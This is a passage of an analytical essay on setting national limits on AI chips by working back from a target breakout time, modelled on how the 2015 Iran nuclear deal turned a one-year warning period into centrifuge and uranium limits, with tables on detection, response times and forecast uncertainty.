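# Setting national limits on AI chips from a target breakout time

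## Breakout time, compute limits and the units used

Breakout time is a term from nuclear arms control. It means the time a state would need to get from what an agreement allows to what it forbids, whether the state broke the agreement openly or in secret. The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted Iran to stay about a year away from having the material for a bomb, and they worked backwards from that year to the equipment and uranium Iran could keep. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence could use the same method, with computer chips in place of centrifuges. If a group of states agreed not to build a certain kind of AI system, and each wanted at least a year's warning if another broke the agreement, they could work backwards from that year to the number of AI chips each could keep.

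The year in that question is the target warning period, the shortest breakout time an agreement's designers mean to guarantee. The answer is a chip ceiling, the maximum total AI computing power a state may hold.

Krepon (2013), in *How Long an “Interim”?*, wrote of Iran that a longer breakout time helps intelligence analysts more than it helps military planners, because analysts need time to piece together evidence that a state is cheating. Other governments then have to agree on what the evidence means and act on it. The response window is the part of the breakout time when they can still act effectively. Slow detection shortens this window by delaying its start.

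### Training and the units of computing

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Engineers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They start with more or less random values, give the model some text to predict, measure how far off the predictions are, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Then they repeat this an enormous number of times. One complete round of training, from start to finish, is called a training run.

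Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it, run the model (inference) or train it further. The weights matter to an agreement because a violator who has them does not have to start training from random numbers.

Each adjustment during training is done by multiplying and adding, and the usual measure of a training run is the total number of these operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took less, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

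The breakout calculation depends on the endpoint compute, which is the total FLOP that a violator would need to reach the prohibited capability with the algorithms available at the time. This total falls over time because researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of computing produces. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the endpoint compute halves.

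FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. The common reference for chip speed is Nvidia's H100 AI chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. MIRI puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab would own a cluster of about that size. Since chips differ in speed, agreements and forecasts tend to use H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

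No training run gets the full advertised speed of its chips, because chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from one another, and some break down. Utilisation is the share of the advertised speed that a run achieves. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent when they estimate what training runs cost, and the examples below do the same.

Builders also group chips into clusters to reduce this waiting. A large run divides its work among thousands of chips that have to exchange results constantly, so builders put the chips in a cluster close together and connect them with very fast links.

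### Limits on runs, clusters and stocks

An agreement can cap a single training run, measured in FLOP, or it can cap a single cluster or all the chips a state owns, both measured in H100-equivalents. Most public discussion is about runs, probably because researchers publish and compare FLOP totals. But a limit on runs gives no warning time by itself.

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the prohibited system would take one run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Both are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic, and nobody has proposed them as the point where danger begins. Suppose also that a state has 330,000 H100-equivalents, which it lawfully uses to run existing models for paying customers. With 16-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and all of them together perform 1.65 × 10²⁰. In a week (604,800 seconds), they could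 perform about 10²⁶ operations, enough for the entire prohibited run.

So this state has never broken the agreement, yet it could have the prohibited system within a week if its government stopped serving customers and started the run. Inspectors might notice within an hour, which would leave their governments just under a week to meet, decide and act.

A stricter run limit does not help much here, though it does leave a violator with weaker models to start from. If the designers lowered the limit from 10²⁵ to 10²², the violator would still need a week, because the calculation depends only on the endpoint compute, the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation. Of these, an agreement can most directly control the number of chips. To stretch the week into a year, with everything else unchanged, the state would have to give up 51 of every 52 chips and keep about 6,300.

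A cluster limit determines which chips inspectors monitor, but it doesn't cap a country's total computing power. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, requires any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a monitored facility. A group at or below that limit is an exempt cluster, which its owner may hold without monitoring. The state in the example could comply by putting all 330,000 chips in one monitored facility. If the agreement had no other rule, the state could also split them into 20,625 clusters of 16, and inspectors would see none of them. Training one model across thousands of scattered clusters is hard because the links between them are slow, and the draft would restrict research into better ways of doing it.

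A chip ceiling limits a state's whole stock of AI chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the United States' AI computing power at about nine times China's. If both countries had the same run limit, started from equally good models and could use their whole stocks, the United States would need one week to reach an endpoint that took China nine. The world's total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, written for the research group Epoch AI. If a state's stock grew at that rate and the run limit stayed the same, its breakout time would fall from a week to about two days within a year.

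Other proposals limit what companies do with their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose having auditors verify how AI companies divide their computing power, and capping the share that goes to research on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems) by a year. That year is how much later the dangerous system would arrive if everybody complied, so it differs from a year of breakout time, which concerns somebody who stops complying. Companies would still be free to own the chips under such a cap, and one that stopped complying could move them back to capabilities research very quickly.

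The one-week figure is only a first approximation. It leaves out preparation, failed attempts and the smaller experiments that come before a big run, all of which would give the other states more time. It also leaves out factors that would give them less time. Training with 8-bit numbers would double the speed of the chips and cut the week to three and a half days. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would also halve the time. The violator may be able to skip part of the training by starting from stored weights. It may also have undeclared chips, which it has not reported to inspectors. If the ceiling is 6,300 chips and the state has hidden another 6,300, the year of warning falls to six months.

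### A safe level or a safe distance

A ceiling can be meant to ensure that everything under it is harmless, or that everything under it is far enough from harm. The second kind may rule out things that are harmless in themselves, just as people put a fence some way back from a cliff even though the ground at the edge is safe to stand on.

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, belongs mostly to the first kind. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prevent the creation of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, by prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring smaller ones and restricting research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues do not derive these numbers from a warning period. They argue for conservative limits because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and a threshold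 set too high could be disastrous. MIRI's summary of the fifteen articles also lists no ceiling on a state's total stock of chips, though coalition inspectors would monitor the chips in their facilities and the factories that make new ones. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, during which the others may ensure that it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. A state that means to cheat has no reason to give notice, however, so the rule does not guarantee a year's warning.

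A September 2026 proposal for a pause in frontier AI, written with an approaching summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in mind, openly borrows its approach from the Iran deal. It would set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to go from that level to gravely dangerous capabilities. The main argument for this is that AI models help to build their successors. Half a bomb's worth of enriched uranium doesn't speed up the enrichment of the other half, but a model that is most of the way to a dangerous capability can speed up the remaining research. The step from 80 to 100 percent of the way would therefore take less time than the step from 60 to 80. If that is right, 80 percent could be a bad place to set the limit even if a model at that level were harmless in itself.

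On this view, an agreement could also trade the number of chips against the strength of the model, up to a point. One that permits a stronger model and N chips might give the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and 2N chips. However, the proposal gives no value for N and does not calculate how many chips a warning period of two or three years would allow.

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents its recommended "Plan A" as a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, make AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. Computing power keeps growing under the deal. As a safeguard, the plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the chips added since the deal would be destroyed if it collapsed. The plan's opening statement of its aims gives no target breakout time, but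 destroying chips would affect breakout time by reducing the violator's stock after a breach, whereas a ceiling reduces it beforehand. The amount of warning this provides depends on whether the chips are actually destroyed, and how quickly.

The obvious weakness of a limit based on distance is that somebody has to estimate the endpoint compute, and MIRI points out that nobody knows it. If the true figure in the example were 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the assumed one, the state with 6,300 chips would have a breakout time of about five weeks instead of a year. But a limit based on a safe level depends on the same unknown, because anyone who calls 10²⁴ FLOP conservative is guessing that danger lies some way above it. To use a target breakout time, designers at least have to write their guess down as a number, so others can check how much warning would remain if the guess is wrong.

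## How the Iran nuclear deal turned one year into limits

The negotiators of the Iran deal knew the endpoint, an advantage that nobody has with AI. Physicists can calculate how much work it takes to produce a bomb's worth of uranium, and inspectors had years of records on how fast Iran's machines did that work. Breakout time was therefore roughly the remaining work divided by the speed of the machines. Iran reached the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States on 14 July 2015, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* (2022).

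### The work in one bomb

Uranium's lighter atoms, U-235, fuel a nuclear explosion, but they make up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Power reactors mostly run on uranium with 3 to 5 percent U-235, and weapons normally use about 90 percent. Enrichment means raising that share. Iran does it by turning uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spinning the gas in centrifuges, which push the heavier atoms outwards. One centrifuge raises the share very little, so engineers connect them in groups of around 170, called cascades, and pass the gas through them in turn. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how their operators run them.

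Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Uranium enters a cascade as feed and leaves as product, which has more U-235 than the feed, and tails, which have less. Let F, P and T be the masses of feed, product and tails in kilograms, and f, p and t their shares of U-235. No uranium disappears on the way, so

F = P + T and fF = pP + tT.

The separative work is then

P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

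V is a weighting that grows as a mixture gets closer to pure in either isotope. An SWU is a unit of work, like a FLOP in AI, and a centrifuge's speed is measured in SWU per year.

*Coming Up Short*, an online essay on Iranian breakout scenarios, works through the formula in two steps. Making one kilogram of uranium at 3.67 percent, the highest level the deal allowed, takes about 4.7 SWU. Turning about 1,000 kg of this material into 25 kg at 90 percent takes another 1,000 SWU. Enriching from 0.7 to 3.67 percent therefore accounts for 4,700 of the 5,700 SWU, because most of the heavier atoms are removed in that step. Natural uranium has about 140 heavier atoms for each atom of U-235. At 3.67 percent there are 26, and at 20 percent there are four.

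The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, defines a bomb's worth, or "significant quantity", as 25 kg of U-235, which is contained in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. This figure is a convention, and *Uranium*, a chapter of the Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (2015), calls it somewhat arbitrary because a bomb could in theory use less. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspections department, estimated that producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU) (Heinonen (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*). The two-step calculation gives a higher figure because it discards tails that are still richer than natural uranium.

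The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1s, its oldest and least capable centrifuge. According to Heinonen, an IR-1 performed 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. The 5,060 machines would therefore take just under 12 months to do 5,000 SWU at the higher rate and nearly 16 months at the lower one.

Iran could also keep 300 kg of gas enriched to 3.67 percent, which shortens these times. About a third of the gas's weight is fluorine, so it holds roughly 200 kg of uranium. Enriching uranium to this level takes 4.7 SWU per kilogram, so Iran has already done about 950 SWU of the work. That leaves about 4,050 SWU, which takes 10 to 13 months.

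The US government's figure of at least a year falls within that range. According to *Uranium*, the figure is based on the machines performing as inspectors had observed and the cascades staying in their existing arrangement, which was not the best one for making bomb material. *Coming Up Short* calculates the time month by month and reaches a similar figure. It assumes that Iran starts with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year and installs two more cascades every month, and it counts the whole 300 kg as uranium. Iran then has enough 3.67 percent uranium after seven months and enough 90 percent uranium after nine. The time needed to rearrange the cascades brings the total closer to a year.

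### From a year to 5,060 machines

Before the deal, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, according to Ernest Moniz, then the US energy secretary (Moniz (2015), in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee*). Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, an interview with a former US nuclear security official, says the negotiators were instructed to keep it at one year for a decade or more. It compares the variables to sliders, because a negotiator could allow a larger stock of uranium and keep the same breakout time by allowing fewer centrifuges.

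Early in the talks the United States proposed a limit of 1,500 IR-1s, according to an essay that the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, published before the deal. Iran insisted on keeping more. At 1 SWU a year each, 1,500 machines would take three years and four months to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium. But if Iran already had plenty of uranium at 3.67 percent, only the last 1,000 SWU would remain, which would take eight months. So even this strict limit would have missed the one-year target without a limit on the stock of enriched uranium. With the same stock, 5,060 machines would take less than two and a half months.

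Iran held nearly 12,000 kg of low-enriched uranium gas before the deal and agreed to give up all but 300 kg. This allowed it to keep more than three times as many centrifuges as the Americans had first offered. Near the final limits, each extra 100 kg of gas would have been equivalent to about 320 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment, so the negotiators would have had to remove roughly 320 IR-1 centrifuges to offset it.

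But two combinations with the same breakout time may not be equally safe. A state can keep to a limit on machines by installing no more, but to stay under a limit on the stock it must keep getting rid of uranium. David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, told the Senate that the permitted machines could produce about 100 kg of gas a month, a third of the allowance (Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*). Iran therefore had to export it, dilute it or stop producing. FPRI warned that Iran could fake an industrial accident or a shipping delay and let the stock build up before anyone was sure a breakout had begun. Albright estimated that a stock of more than about 1,200 kg could bring breakout below six months.

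The Obama administration thought a year would be enough time to detect a violation and respond with diplomacy or force, according to *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (Heinonen and Henderson, 2015). Heinonen expected inspectors to notice an open violation within about two weeks, but a concealed one could take three months or more, because laboratories would have to analyse environmental samples and then confirm the results with a second set. Gary Samore, who coordinated arms control in Obama's White House, said the administration also needed a one-year breakout time to sell the deal to Congress and US allies, FPRI reports. None of this explains why the target had to be 12 months rather than 10 or 15.

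The agreement limits machines and material but "does not explicitly mandate" a one-year breakout time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2023). If the negotiators had miscalculated, Iran could have complied with every limit and still been less than a year from a bomb's worth of uranium.

### Was it really a year?

Specialists calculated quite different breakout times from nearly the same limits. Albright's institute calculated a year for 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium, according to FPRI. Heinonen calculated seven to eight months for 6,500 centrifuges and the same amount of uranium, and he asked what assumptions Washington was using.

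Albright agreed with the government as long as Iran used only the machines it was allowed to run. With about 6,000 IR-1s and 300 kg of gas, his model gave a breakout time of 12 to 14 months on average and 11 to 12 at worst. But Iran was going to keep its other centrifuges in monitored storage, including roughly 1,200 of the newer IR-2m, each of which performs about 4 SWU a year. When Albright assumed that Iran would break the deal and install these first, at two cascades a month, the breakout time fell to six or seven months. If Iran reinstalled only IR-1s, it fell to nine or ten, which he did not consider a significant change given the uncertainties.

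The result for the IR-2m is plausible because 1,200 of these centrifuges, once installed, would add 4,800 SWU a year and nearly double Iran's capacity.

Moniz had told the same Senate committee that Iran would need two to three years to reinstall everything. Albright calculated that this meant reinstalling two to three cascades a month, at least as fast as he had assumed. If a violator needs only its best few cascades, the time to reinstall all of them doesn't matter much. It matters more whether Iran could have got the IR-2ms working promptly. Nobody outside Iran could be sure, since it had never run those particular cascades at its main plant.

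Another dispute concerned how much enrichment an IR-1 could do in a year. Iran used a figure of 0.66 SWU, and Washington used 0.9 to 1.0. But the head of Iran's atomic agency had said in 2014 that the machines yielded somewhat less than 2 SWU in practice. Heinonen and Henderson took this to refer to the weight of the gas and converted it to 1.3 SWU for the uranium alone, which would put breakout at seven or eight months. They recommended limiting total capacity to 5,000 SWU a year, whatever the number of machines. The final deal kept the limit on machines, but according to *Uranium* it also required Iran and the IAEA to agree on how to measure performance, so that a significant improvement in the IR-1 would breach the limit.

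The Americans did not have to rely on Iranian statements for their figure. *In U.S. Labs, a Race to Stop Iran* (Sanger and Broad, 2015) describes a secret replica of Iranian nuclear facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The United States also tests its assumptions on a working cascade of IR-1s, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). This evidence makes 1.3 SWU look rather high for the machines as Iran was running them, though it could not show how much Iran might improve them.

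### The planned decline and the actual one

The one-year breakout time was only supposed to last a decade. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) describes a confidential plan that Iran had negotiated as part of the deal. From year 11 to year 13, Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges. It could have 3,500 if each performed 3.6 SWU a year or less, and 2,500 if each performed 5 or more. At those two thresholds, the total is about 12,500 SWU a year.

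The rule would still count a machine that performed 6 SWU as one that performed 5, so Iran could have reached 15,000 SWU by making its centrifuges spin faster. Even without the extra speed, two cascades of still newer models would bring the total to 14,567 SWU, about three times the original capacity. The institute divided 12 months by three to get a breakout time of four months at the end of year 13. It had estimated six months in 2015, before it saw the plan. After year 15, when the limits on stocks and enrichment levels also ended, Albright expected breakout time to shrink to a few days.

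In *Testimony by Stephen Rademaker to the House Foreign Relations Committee*, Rademaker asked why a year of warning that was so important in 2015 would stop being important 10 or 15 years later. The best available answer was that Iran could have expanded sooner without a deal. *Uranium* accordingly describes the deal as postponing the day when a quick breakout becomes credible. That delay is valuable, but less valuable than a guaranteed year of warning.

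President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, before the planned decline in breakout time could begin, and the IAEA found Iran exceeding some limits from July 2019. By mid-2020, estimates of breakout time ranged from three to six months, according to the Arms Control Association. In March 2022, a State Department official put it at as little as one week. In May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed it as "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

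In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. UN sanctions returned that September, according to a summary of the Congressional Research Service's *Report to Congress on Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). More air strikes began in February 2026. That June, Iran reaffirmed in a memorandum with the United States that it would not develop nuclear weapons. By October 2026, the Congressional Research Service described the deal as "effectively" no longer in force.

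Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites in November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that they also had not seen another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran had declared the year before. The IAEA estimates that Iran still has about 441 kg of gas enriched to 60 percent, which Iran's foreign minister says is under rubble. Breakout time is calculated the same way as in 2015, but outsiders no longer have reliable numbers for the calculation.

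Going back to the 2015 limits would not bring breakout time back to a year, because Iran has learned to build and run better centrifuges. *Coming Up Short* assumes machines of about 6 SWU a year, installed at Iran's 2025 rate of six cascades a month. Each month would then add more capacity than all 5,060 IR-1s had. Even starting with no installed centrifuges and no enriched uranium, Iran would need only six or seven months to break out. This assumes that Iran has the machines in storage, which is uncertain after the bombing. If it does, even limits of zero on installed centrifuges and enriched uranium would not restore a one-year breakout time.

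### What breakout estimates omit

To turn enriched uranium gas into a weapon, Iran would have to convert the gas to metal, shape the metal into a core, build the explosive system around it and fit the result to a missile. US intelligence estimated in 2015 that these steps would take about a year. The Congressional Research Service explains that Iran could do them while it was enriching uranium, so the whole project would also take about a year. Breakout time doesn't count these steps, which made little difference while the deal was working. It mattered much more in 2022, when enriching enough uranium for a bomb would have taken a week and the other steps still about a year.

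The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* argues that Iran would hardly risk an international crisis for a single untested weapon, and that making several would take longer. The one-year estimate also covered only declared plants, while the paper says that a state that wanted a bomb would be more likely to use secret plants than to race for one in inspected plants.

A country can shorten its breakout time without intending to build a weapon. Iran's fell sharply between 2019 and 2020, but the Arms Control Association saw no sign that Iran's leaders had decided to build one. It judged that they were pressing the other parties to the deal to lift sanctions. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), former US intelligence official Eric Brewer thought Iran was "unlikely" to attempt a breakout even if it would take less than a year.

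FPRI doubted that a longer breakout time was always better for Iran's opponents. Iran might be more willing to attempt a breakout if it expected a year of meetings and bargaining than if it expected to be bombed within weeks. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 2014 hearing, *Dismantling Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, one speaker doubted that even a year would leave any option except a military one.

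A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that breakout was a "useful metric" for quantifying US goals and a framework for negotiating technical limits on enrichment. The negotiations support this modest claim. Although a breakout estimate can't predict what Iran's leaders will do, negotiators can use it to work out how many centrifuges Iran should give up in exchange for keeping another 100 kg of uranium. It also makes sense to count fissile material, even though it is only part of a weapon, because the steps after enrichment are easier to hide.

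The deal needed other rules for secret plants. Moniz pointed to inspectors' access to the whole supply chain, from uranium to centrifuge manufacturing, and to a procedure that would get them into suspicious sites within 24 days. Albright thought 24 days could be long enough to clear out a small plant with up to a few hundred advanced centrifuges, though not one with thousands. A breakout estimate based on declared plants was therefore reliable only if inspectors could find undeclared ones.

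### Where AI differs from uranium

The same division works for AI, with chips in place of centrifuges, FLOP in place of SWU and stored weights in place of enriched uranium. But these inputs don't behave like their nuclear counterparts.

Because enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges faster, the Institute for Science and International Security could divide 12 months by three when capacity tripled. But AI models help to build their successors, so the work may speed up during the breakout. If a breakout would take 12 months at a steady pace, and the models a violator trains in the first six months double its pace, the second half of the work takes three months and the warning shrinks from 12 months to nine. To guarantee a year, the designers of an agreement would have to estimate this acceleration and set a lower chip ceiling.

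Uranium gets easier to enrich as the enrichment level rises. According to the Arms Control Association, reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort of reaching weapons grade. This follows from a known formula, so negotiators knew how much easier enrichment would get and could ban the higher levels outright. There is no comparable formula for how much a given AI model speeds up research.

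Limiting AI chips would also cost a country more than limiting centrifuges cost Iran. Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges at its enrichment plants, and putting two-thirds of them into storage cost it little income. In Albright's view, the enrichment programme made no economic sense anyway. AI chips run services that people pay for, and the state in the earlier example would have to give up 51 of every 52. Chips would also be harder to count, because they have many owners and are already spread across many countries. Even in Iran, where centrifuges had essentially one owner, Albright warned that inspectors could not verify how many the country had made. Some experts thought it might have 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges instead of 1,200.

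The Iran deal also limited one country at the insistence of six others, five of which had nuclear weapons. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would have to accept limits themselves, including on chips their companies had bought for ordinary business.

The largest difference between the Iran deal and a limit on AI chips is how well the endpoint is known. In 2015 the published estimates all used the same endpoint, 25 kg of U-235, and still ranged from about six to 14 months, mostly because of disagreements about the centrifuges. AI chips are comparatively well understood, but the endpoint compute is unknown. The United States could check its figure for the IR-1 centrifuge by running a cascade of them. There is no equivalent check for endpoint compute, because running the experiment would mean building the prohibited system.

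## Choosing the target warning period

A longer warning period means a lower limit on chips. In the earlier example, a state could keep about 6,300 chips if the target was one year but only 2,100 if it was three. The Iran negotiators chose a year partly because they thought it was long enough to respond and partly because they had to satisfy Congress. An AI agreement would require states to give up much more, so its designers would need a better reason for not choosing a shorter target, such as six months. They could start by adding up the time other states would need to stop a violation.

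### From the violation to the response

The other states have to notice the violation, confirm it, decide what to do and wait for their response to take effect. American officials divided the problem similarly in 1989, when they assessed how to verify START, a planned treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. They distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered strategically and having countermeasures ready in time, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of agreements to pause AI.

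Inspectors take longer to notice a violation if they check rarely or if each check is unlikely to reveal it. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary gives two standard detection probabilities for checks on nuclear material, 90 percent ("high") and 20 percent ("low"). Even at 20 percent, monthly checks would have a 49 percent chance of catching a violation within three months and a 93 percent chance within a year, if the checks were independent.

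Confirmation takes time because some alarms are false, and a sensible government would check an alarm before destroying a data centre over it. The IAEA usually accepts a false-alarm probability of up to 5 percent in statistical tests for missing material. If inspectors ran one such test a month at 5 percent, they would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

States can decide faster if they make part of the decision in advance. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that an AI agreement needs a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and a scale of consequences that might begin with stricter inspections or the loss of market access. MIRI envisages escalating from diplomacy and sanctions to destroying AI infrastructure. Some responses work faster than others. Cutting the power to a data centre stops a training run at once, but sanctions stop it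 only if the government gives in.

The following durations are assumptions, chosen to show how the parts add up. The response in both columns is to disable the violator's chips.

| Part of the warning period | Open violation | Concealed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.5 months | 6 months |
| Confirm | 0.5 months | 3 months |
| Decide | 1 month | 3 months |
| Response takes effect | 1 month | 1 month |
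| Total | 3 months | 13 months |

If the other states relied on sanctions that took a year to work, the totals would rise to 14 and 24 months. A one-year warning period would then be too short even for a violation everybody could see.

All four parts must be completed before the violator finishes training. Daley writes that if inspectors detect a run only after the violator has trained and copied the model, the result is "information, not a warning". Iran would still have had to turn its enriched uranium into a weapon, but a violator can start using a new model almost as soon as training ends.

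### How quickly nuclear inspectors aim to notice

The IAEA has a method for setting the first part of the period. It estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb, and uses these conversion times to decide how quickly inspectors should detect a theft or diversion. The table combines the conversion times from the IAEA's 2022 glossary with the detection goals from the 2001 edition.

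| Diverted material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals determine how often inspectors visit. They could leave very little time to respond after a diversion is detected, because each goal is at least as long as the slowest conversion in its row. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could have the components ready about three weeks before the next one. The conversion times exclude transport and final assembly, which would add some time, and are for a state that has already built its facilities and tested the process.

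These goals also depend on what inspectors know about the state. The 2001 glossary allows longer goals where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The 2022 edition describes plans for individual states, with targets such as a required probability of detecting a diversion within a given time.

Under the same approach, the frequency of AI chip inspections would depend on how quickly the chips could finish a prohibited run. In the earlier example, 330,000 chips could do it in a week, so even weekly inspections might be too late. With 6,300 chips, the run would take a year, and reliable monthly inspections would leave at least 11 months to respond.

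For now, though, an inspector might not be able to tell what the chips are doing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, although five years of serious effort could make this possible. They expect intelligence gathered without the other state's cooperation to be of limited use, because it doesn't reliably reveal the details of a computation. MIRI lists supplier audits, satellite images, power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers as ways to catch covert projects, but does not estimate how many months detection would take.

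Covert projects might be slow as well as hard to find. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a state using a hidden 1.5 percent of its computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If so, inspectors could take years to find the project and still be in time. But *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the AI Futures Project, says the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. An agreement could reasonably set a much longer detection goal for small hidden stocks than for declared chips, if inspectors had some way of knowing that the stocks were small.

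### A margin for error

The September 2026 proposal for a pause in frontier AI sets a target of two to three years, to give confidence that a violator would need at least one year to reach gravely dangerous capabilities, such as AI that improves itself without human help or enables biological attacks. It includes this margin because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. If a three-year estimate turned out to be three times too long, there would still be a year of warning, while the same error in a one-year estimate would leave four months.

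The author bases the one-year minimum on how slowly institutions act, noting that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year, but admits that the choice is "somewhat arbitrary". A year would be more than enough for the open violation in the table of assumed durations and slightly too short for the concealed one. The minimum would be easier to defend if it came from adding up such durations, even roughly, because other people could then dispute each one.

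The size of the margin depends on how wrong the estimates may be. If they can never be wrong by more than a factor of three, an estimate of three years guarantees one. Forecasts don't usually come with such a guarantee, so suppose instead that the true breakout time is within a factor of three of the estimate 90 percent of the time, and is as likely to be longer as shorter. If the logarithm of the error follows a normal distribution, the median estimate has to be

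required minimum × 3^(z / 1.645),

where z depends on how confident the designers want to be. For a one-year minimum, 90 percent confidence (z = 1.28) requires an estimate of about 2.4 years, 95 percent (z = 1.645) requires three and 99 percent (z = 2.33) requires 4.7.

The answer changes considerably if "within a factor of three" is true only 68 percent of the time, which corresponds to one standard deviation.

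| Median estimate | Chance of at least one year, if 90% of true values are within a factor of three | The same chance, if 68% are within a factor of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 50% |
| 2 years | 85% | 74% |
| 3 years | 95% | 84% |
| 5 years | 99% | 93% |

So the proposal's reasoning works for a three-year target if its author judges the uncertainty fairly well. A two-year target leaves little margin, with a 15 to 26 percent chance of getting less than one year of warning.

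Three years may be too short because the response time is also uncertain. Suppose the other states expect to need a year to respond and are again 90 percent confident that their estimate is within a factor of three of the true value. Suppose also that the error in this estimate is independent of the error in breakout time. To be 95 percent confident of responding in time, they would need an estimated breakout time of 4.7 years. If only the breakout time is uncertain, but by a factor of ten, they would need ten years. An error that large is conceivable because nobody knows the endpoint compute.

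Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's forecasts of how long AI would take to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The medians range from 9 to 18 months, while the 90th percentiles, which represent slow progress, range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Progress that slow would give the other states more warning than they planned for, but forecasters who can't rule out 15 years may also find it hard to rule out a period as short as six months.

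The proposal estimates that, at the pace of September 2026, AI capable of fully improving itself was only one or two years away. Halting further progress would therefore not be enough to meet a target of two to three years. States would also have to reduce their chips, delete some of their strongest models, or do both.

### The monitoring that countries would pay for

Gan considers the warning period from the violator's side and asks how much monitoring would make cheating not worth the risk. In the model, a leading country and a follower both pause AI development. The follower is six months behind, but would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work while the leader stayed paused. At first, about four-fifths of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. This source runs out as the gap closes, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research.

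To stay ahead, the leader has to detect the violation and restart its own programme before the follower catches up:

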